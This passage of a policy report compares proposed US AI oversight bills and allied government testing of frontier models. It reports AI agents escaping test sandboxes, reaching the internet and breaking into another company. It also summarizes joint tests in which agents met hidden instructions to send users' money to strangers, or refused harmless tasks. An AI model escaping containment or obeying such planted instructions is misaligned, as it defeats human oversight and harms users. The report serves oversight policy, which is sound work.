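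The commission has several protections against regulatory capture. It has generally moved resident inspectors to another site within seven years, and it bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. Plant owners pay for most of the commission's budget, but the money goes to the commission, which hires and promotes the inspectors.

The evidence that resident inspectors prevent accidents is limited. American nuclear plants became much more reliable after the 1980s, but in the same years INPO, the industry's own inspection body, was also inspecting them, and there were new training rules and new owners. Every plant had residents, so there are no plants without them to compare against. In a 1989 study of the commission's inspections, the economist Jonathan Feinstein estimated that many violations went undetected and that some inspectors caught far more than others.

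Resident inspectors can miss serious problems, as they did at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that acid that had leaked for years had eaten a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold the pressure. The commission's review found that inspectors had known of several symptoms, such as filters clogging with rust, but had not recognized what they meant. OpenAI's staff made much the same mistake in 2026, when they saw their agents' messages but did not grasp their significance.

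Bank examiners have had similar trouble. About 65 of them worked inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when a group of traders lost more than $6 billion. Senate investigators found that the bank had not properly told its regulator about the trades. An evaluator at an AI company would need direct access to the logs, because working on site is of little use if managers choose what the evaluator sees.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

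A nuclear reactor stays in one place and changes slowly, and its license specifies in detail how it must run, so a resident inspector can compare what the operators do with what the license requires. An AI model may run in several data centers and in a contractor's test environment at once, and the company may replace it within months. Resident evaluators would spend most of their time reading records of what AI agents had done, and they would need AI tools to read more than a tiny sample. Those tools could miss the same problems that the models they were checking miss.

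Rotation would also be harder in AI than in nuclear power. The nuclear industry has dozens of sites, and many inspectors learned the work in the Navy, so the commission can find people whose careers don't depend on the companies. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they employ most of the people who understand them. An evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would bring knowledge of OpenAI's unreleased research. Seven years would also be too long a posting in a field that changes this fast. Moving evaluators between companies and the testing center might work better, with a waiting period before they could take an industry job.

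Still, having residents on site could be more valuable in AI than in nuclear power, because outsiders know much less about AI to begin with. A nuclear regulator without residents would still have license documents and decades of operating data. No government seems to have known before July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had been getting onto the internet since May.

### One model under three laws

The table shows what would likely happen to a hypothetical AI company under each bill, based on what is known of each bill. It assumes that all three became law on July 1, 2027, so the SAFE AI Act's main duties began on January 1, 2029. The company starts training a model in February 2029. In April, an agent reaches the internet during a hacking test but harms nobody. In June, the company's engineers begin using the model to write code, and in September the company wants to sell it.

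| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: training starts | Company staff see the model | Company staff see the model | Evaluators are on site; the center can limit growth |
| April: the agent escapes | Company must recognize the event and decide whether to report it | Company staff are the first who could notice | Evaluators could learn of it the same day |
| June: internal use | Company decides | Company decides | Evaluators test first; the commerce secretary can object |
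| September: release | A verifier checks the company's work; officials can block the model | The company waits for approval | The model must meet federal standards; the secretary can block it |

The bills' effects differ most in April, when an early warning would be most useful. Under the FRONTIER Act, an official might hear of the escape in an incident report, if the definition of an incident covers escapes that hurt nobody. California's definition did not cover the much worse escape at OpenAI. The MONITOR Act gives the government its strongest position in September, when it can withhold approval. But by then engineers would have used the model for three months, and it might have helped write the next one.

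Under the SAFE AI Act, an evaluator could ask in April whether the company had fixed the sandbox before it resumed testing. The evaluator might not understand what had happened, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. If the evaluator did understand, the commerce secretary could have the facts within a day, instead of relying on a phone call from a rival company, as happened in June 2026.

A political appointee whose department promotes American business would still make the final decision. Rasser's proposed agency would add an independent check on the evidence before an order is issued. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act combines strong oversight with due process. The protection this gives a company will depend on the evidence the secretary must show and how quickly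 a court can review it.

### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as a means to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with a much narrower test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's SB 53, which are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

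Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies and their models, and would have to report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this condition is not enough if a company can hire a different evaluator the next year.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's proposed bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish their findings and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

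That criticism is fair if the government's current powers are legally sound. The Commerce Department did not have to show a risk of 50 casualties before it restricted Fable 5. But many lawyers doubted that its order was legal, and a clear, narrow power may be more useful in an emergency than a broad one that a judge could strike down. Anthropic's test is flawed because it requires the harm to be "imminent". By the time officials can prove that a billion-dollar attack is close, a downloaded model cannot be recalled, and a hosted one may already have caused the damage. A lower threshold for short pauses and a higher one for long suspensions would protect companies without making officials wait so long.

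### Preemption of state law

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can either allow or forbid stronger state laws. All three bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

Congress had argued about preempting state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing many of these laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan revived preemption for a three-year period. It was aimed at state laws that specifically regulate how developers build models, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act also had a preemption clause. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticized that clause and the lack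 of a whistleblower channel. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

The case for a ceiling is that a company trains one model for the whole country. It can't easily build a separate version for California, so the strictest large state ends up setting policy for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Fifty sets of audits would also burden a small developer far more than Google.

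So far, state laws place only a modest burden on AI companies. Only California, New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws, and the first two are closely aligned. A company that faces different reporting deadlines can send every report by the earliest one. The case for overriding these laws would be stronger if states began to impose incompatible requirements, such as different tests with different passing scores.

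Whether preemption is worth accepting also depends on what Congress offers in return. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft, which included $100 million a year for the testing center, the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed up to then. But he judged the draft, as written, to be worse than no law because its preemption was so sweeping. One compromise would let a company satisfy a state's rule by meeting a federal rule that is at least as strict. States could still act where Congress had not, and companies would not have to repeat the same audit.

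### The case against a new regulator

In March 2026, the White House released a different plan, a legislative framework that asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. Existing agencies would deal with AI in their own fields, drawing on standards developed by industry. Congress would override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, but states would keep general powers, such as those to protect children and prevent fraud.

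Using existing agencies makes sense. The Food and Drug Administration already knows how a faulty diagnosis can harm a patient, which a new AI regulator would have to learn. But those agencies regulate particular uses, and none is responsible for an unreleased model that escapes a test and breaks into another company. The framework also came before Mythos Preview, the escaped agents and the accord.

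A shortage of experts is a more serious objection. If the SAFE AI Act placed ten evaluators at each of the six companies in the accord, at $300,000 a year each including overhead, they would cost $18 million a year, nearly twice the testing center's budget. Congress could easily find the money, but it would be harder to find 60 people who could spot a subtle failure and would accept a government salary. Britain's institute has recruited a larger team, but for research rather than inspections.

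Critics also fear that delay would help China. That risk depends more on when a check happens than on how long it lasts. A 30-day wait before release costs a company a month of sales, but its researchers can keep working on the next model, so its lead over foreign rivals shrinks by much less than a month per model. A 30-day wait before *internal* use can also delay the next model, because developers use each model to help build the next. A company that trained four generations of models one after another could lose up to four months, about as long as the shortest recent estimate of the gap between closed and open models on Britain's cyber tests.

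The SAFE AI Act is therefore the best of the three bills for human control, but also the most vulnerable to the argument about China. Resident evaluators could reduce this conflict by testing a model during training, so that the company would seldom have to stop and wait. Officials could also allow low-risk internal uses during testing and delay only the riskiest, such as giving a model control over the systems that monitor it.

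AI companies' views have changed with the politics. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licensing for powerful models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a voluntary federal partnership that would shield participating companies from state laws. By August 2026 it wanted California to strengthen SB 53. These changes may be sincere, but they are a reason to write duties that don't depend on the companies' continued support.

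None of the three bills is close to passing. The White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Some Republicans have shown interest. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Maloy supports the SAFE AI Act and that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but President Trump could veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass before it ends on January 3 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

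## Coordination among allied governments

The bills before Congress would regulate American developers, and allied governments have no vote on them. Most allies also have no frontier developer of their own, so they depend on models that American companies build and the US government can restrict. Allied governments have pooled their expertise in testing since 2024 and now largely agree on how to test a model, but their access to unreleased models still depends on the developers and the US government.

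### A network of testing institutes

The main forum is a network of government AI institutes that first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

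The American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year. The network's members said they would now focus on the science of measuring AI. The Trump administration could share this narrow purpose with governments that want much stricter rules, which probably helped keep the United States in the network.

The United States has participated in the network, but selectively. The US testing center hosted the San Diego meeting where the network changed its name. NIST (2026), the center's parent agency, said the center would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that the consensus in San Diego reflected much of the center's own work. The United States was still a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

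In Seoul the members completed their first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which is voluntary. It builds on an earlier NIST publication, so American ideas have spread through the network even as the center's position in Washington weakened. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance is mainly for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose a test, bring out a model's full ability, keep proper logs and make results comparable.

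### The 2025 test of AI agents

The members have also run tests together. Singapore, Japan and Britain led an exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The next exercise, on agents, was more ambitious. The network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Every member except the United States took part, although the testers used some software from the American center.

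*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the exercise in full. Singapore led the half that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. A large closed model and a smaller open one each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group contained a trap that a careful assistant would notice, such as a password in one of the tweets the agent had to post.

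| | Average pass rate | Range across languages |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, closed model | about 46% | 33% to 57% |
| Smaller, open model | about 23% | 14% to 35% |

In the earlier exercise, where models only answered questions, the highest pass rates were about 99%. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a model that refuses to describe a fraud may still help commit one when it has tools.

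Agents also failed tasks by refusing harmless requests or being unable to carry them out. Such failures were common, so the low scores don't mean that the agents did harm in most tasks. Each model attempted each task only once per language, and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks, so the results are too uncertain to rank languages by safety. Scores were slightly higher in English overall, but only because of the larger model.

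The institutes also tried two other AI models as judges, since people can't read every step that thousands of agents take. The better judge disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, so an institute that relied on such judges would tend to report that agents were safer than they are. In one task, the agent was asked to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

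### Getting the same answer from the same test

Britain led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. British, EU and Australian testers gave two open models the same two sets of puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time. They wanted to learn what changes a score when the model and the test stay the same.

Chance strongly affects whether a model solves a puzzle. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, there were 45 that one model solved on some attempts but not on others, and 39 for the other model. Two institutes that each tried every puzzle once could therefore easily report different scores for the same model. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and hardly at all after that.

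Settings can also affect scores. When testers raised the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39%, while the other model was much less sensitive. (The detailed results identify the sensitive model as Model E, but the closing summary says Model F.) Changing the prompt, removing one of the agent's tools, or doubling the amount of text the more verbose model could use made no significant difference.

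Some tests were broken. The instructions for one puzzle referred to encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A capable model could have worked around many of these faults, but they may have made both models look weaker than they were.

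This is the most dangerous kind of error for a government that wants to rely on an ally's test. A low hacking score may mean that a model is harmless or that a file was missing, and the government cannot tell which from the score alone. Seah and colleagues recommend trying several settings on a few tasks first, allowing more text than the model is likely to need, and checking that every task can be solved. The last precaution looks even wiser now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test that may have been partly unsolvable.

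Korea and Singapore have continued the work on a smaller scale. In January 2026 they reported on a joint test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office tasks (Singapore AISI, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026).

### What allies can and cannot share

| What | How far allies share it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Widely, through free software and published guidance | Models may learn published test questions in training |
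| Results | In part | Details can help attackers or reveal company secrets |
| Classified findings | Among a few governments with secure channels | Most of the network's members are outside those channels |
| Unreleased models | Rarely | The developer must agree, and Washington may object |

Canada's institute has argued that reports of test results should be as open as possible about what a test was for and how evaluators ran it, but should withhold biological and hacking test questions and successful ways around a model's safeguards. This approach is sensible, but it gives the public much less than another government needs, because an ally deciding whether to trust a result would most want the withheld material.

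The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on October 13, allows the two countries to exchange sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Only four of the testing network's ten members belong to the Five Eyes. The hacking score at which the US government wants to review a model is classified, so testers in France or Japan, which are outside the alliance, may be unable to learn it through the network.

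Access to unreleased models is even harder to share, because an institute that receives one under an agreement with the developer generally can't pass it on. Lending staff may be easier. If the developer consented, a Canadian tester posted to London could work on a model that Canada's institute had never received. Britain and Canada have agreed to explore such exchanges, along with coordinated evaluations.

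### The agreement between the American and British institutes

The closest partnership between two institutes began in April 2024, when the American commerce secretary and the British technology secretary signed a memorandum of understanding. The institutes planned to align their testing methods, explore staff exchanges and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. Late that year they went further and published the results of joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

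The memorandum gave the American institute, which was new and small, a partner with more money and staff. Britain gained a partner in the country where most of the developers are. But the memorandum was a statement of intent and gave neither institute a right to see any model.

In September 2026, the White House showed how little protection that offered when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. Stan reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The news broke two days after President Trump and Prime Minister Burnham met at the United Nations.

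The administration reversed the decision in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as a softer stance on international safety work, but American developers still don't have to share anything with Britain. By then, Britain was preparing to call for international regulation, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). A written right of access, with notice before either government suspends it, would be a smaller request than international regulation and would more directly address what happened in September.

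### When Washington cut off its allies

Allies had already learned in June how much they depended on American decisions. The export order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline applied equally to Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, despite their intelligence ties with Washington, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). These are the other six G7 members, whose leaders met at Évian, France, three days after the order.

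Some of the affected work was defensive. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that before the order, Anthropic had given organizations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos so they could look for flaws in their own systems. These organizations included health, power, water and communications providers. The European Union was also seeking access so it could study what the model could do.

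At the summit's opening dinner, several delegations discussed the problem with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who had issued the order. They considered a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners might be countries or companies, and the diplomats who described the talks did not say who would choose them. The plan would restore access for the chosen partners, but they would need Washington's continued approval to keep it.

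Two days later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

Other allies looked for ways to depend less on the United States. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". French and German intelligence agencies turned to European AI companies. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) also describes a European plan to strengthen domestic AI and a Canadian plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the big companies. Governments had announced both plans before the order, so the order strengthened an existing wish for more independence.

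Allies will find it hard to get a strong AI model that nobody can switch off. A UN scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. An ally that wants such a model may therefore end up downloading a Chinese one, which could not be suddenly cut off but also could not be recalled.

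America's allies have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the EU can keep an unsafe model out of its very large market. Using either against the United States would be damaging, but both give an American government reason to consult its allies before it acts.

On September 21, a group of national leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which cites AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards. It calls for mandatory safety tests, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The 21 countries behind it do not include the United States or China, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa,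 Asia and Australia* (2026). The signatories can require tests of models sold in their own countries, but most frontier models are developed elsewhere.

In the next initiative, on November 9, leading developers, governments and researchers promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the shared aim as AI that is safe, secure, useful and "widely available to all". After what happened in June, an ally could reasonably care as much about availability as about safety.

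### Mutual recognition

Each government that tests a model adds to the developer's work and may delay the model's release. Under mutual recognition, governments accept each other's test results or approvals instead of repeating the work.

Suppose Britain, Canada and Japan each want 30 days to test a model before its release. If they test it one after another, the company waits 90 days. They could all run the same tests at the same time, but the company would then have to support and secure three separate reviews. Under mutual recognition, they would accept one another's tests, so the company would wait 30 days and the governments could divide the work, with one testing hacking, another biology and the third whether the model stays under control. Together they could do three times as much testing in those 30 days as any of them could alone.

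This requires several things that the network doesn't yet have:

- **Comparable tests.** The governments must agree on the tasks, the settings and the number of attempts.
- **Confidence in the testers.** Each government has to inspect the others' institutes and see how they work.
- **Access to the evidence.** A bare score is not enough, because a broken test can also produce a low one.
- **Legal authority.** A government whose law requires a review must be allowed to rely on a foreign one. Britain's institute doesn't approve models, so there is no British approval for an ally to accept, only findings.

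Governments can take a long time to build confidence in each other's work. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 to accept each other's inspections of drug factories and revised it in 2017. It was not fully working for ordinary human medicines until 2019, because American officials first had to assess the inspectors of every EU country. Drug factories change slowly enough to allow this, but AI tests can be out of date within a year.

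Britain and Canada have taken a modest first step by planning to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good AI security practices, but they have not promised to accept each other's tests.

### Would the weakest tester set the standard?

Critics of mutual recognition worry that a company would take its model to the most lenient institute and then demand acceptance everywhere. For example, if two institutes each catch a certain dangerous flaw 90% of the time and a third catches it only half the time, a company that can choose will prefer the third, and the flaw will get through half the time. If all three tested the model and their mistakes were unrelated, the flaw would get through in only one case out of 200.

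In practice their mistakes would be correlated, because institutes that share methods miss some of the same problems. Three reviews are therefore less useful than they would be if the mistakes were independent, but still more useful than a single review.

Supporters can reply that governments could assign the tester, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, instead of letting the company choose. Governments could also admit only institutes that have passed inspection by the other institutes, and limit which test results they accept from one another. About 30 countries recognize one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. Since 2014 that recognition has generally covered only the less demanding levels of testing, so a country that needs stronger assurance must arrange it separately.

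Each government also needs the right to disagree. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the American approval of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the second crash in March 2019, China and then the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again. The right to disagree worked only after both crashes because no foreign regulator had checked the aircraft closely enough before then.

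Based on the joint tests, governments could start cautiously by accepting one another's logs and raw results but drawing their own conclusions. This would save most of the time, since running the tests usually takes longer than reading the results. A strict government could also keep its own threshold.

### Frameworks, treaties and summits

Governments coordinate through several other channels, none of which lets a government test a model. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, named after the group's 2023 summit, has a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer standard questions about how they manage risk. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare, but nobody audits them. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders' texts from Évian did not mention it, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *A summer of AI summits reveals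 a widening US-China divide*.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has written a binding treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. Countries that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council members. It excludes national defense, lets governments exempt national security work, and mostly does not apply to research on systems not yet available for use. It therefore offers little help with military AI or with AI agents that escape during development.

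The AI summits have had more practical results than their declarations suggest. Britain set up its institute around the first one, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and leaders agreed at the next, in Seoul in 2024, to work toward the network. But the summits can't hold governments to a common position. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement in Paris in February 2025.

### With or without China

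The main argument for working only with allies is secrecy. A good test of hacking ability shows which attacks work, so sharing it with a rival may help that rival carry them out. Allies have secure channels and some experience of trusting each other's inspectors. A small group can also move faster. The United States already prefers this approach for the AI supply chain. Its Pax Silica initiative on chips and minerals had 24 signatories by the end of June. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that provides for five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

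The case for including China is that allied rules don't apply to Chinese developers, whose best open models are only months behind closed models on Britain's cyber tests. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory in Shanghai could break into a hospital in Lyon as easily as one that escaped from a laboratory in San Francisco. A joint slowdown would also be hard to sustain without China.

China is also building institutions. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. A Chinese research academy has invited organizations worldwide to pool their tests and benchmarks. If the allies share nothing with other countries, those countries may adopt Chinese methods, and the two groups' results will be hard to compare.

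All 193 United Nations member states could take part in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva that month. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later expert meeting saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. A forum of that size is better suited to sharing evidence than to agreeing on tests.

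Whether to include China depends on what governments want to share. Hacking tests and ways around safeguards should probably stay among allies. Sharing warnings about escaped agents and methods for containing agents gives a rival much less of an advantage and protects everyone. Nuclear power offers a good precedent. The Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbors about the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, and five months later governments on both sides of the Cold War adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect others.

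A similar agreement for AI would be harder to enforce. Radiation sets off detectors in other countries, as it did in Sweden in 1986, but a hacked company may not know it has been attacked, let alone whose AI agent did it. A government could stay silent and hope that nobody traced the attack. An agreed contact in each capital would still help when a government does want to warn others, and it would cost very little. Britain can propose such contacts in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20, which includes both China and the United States.
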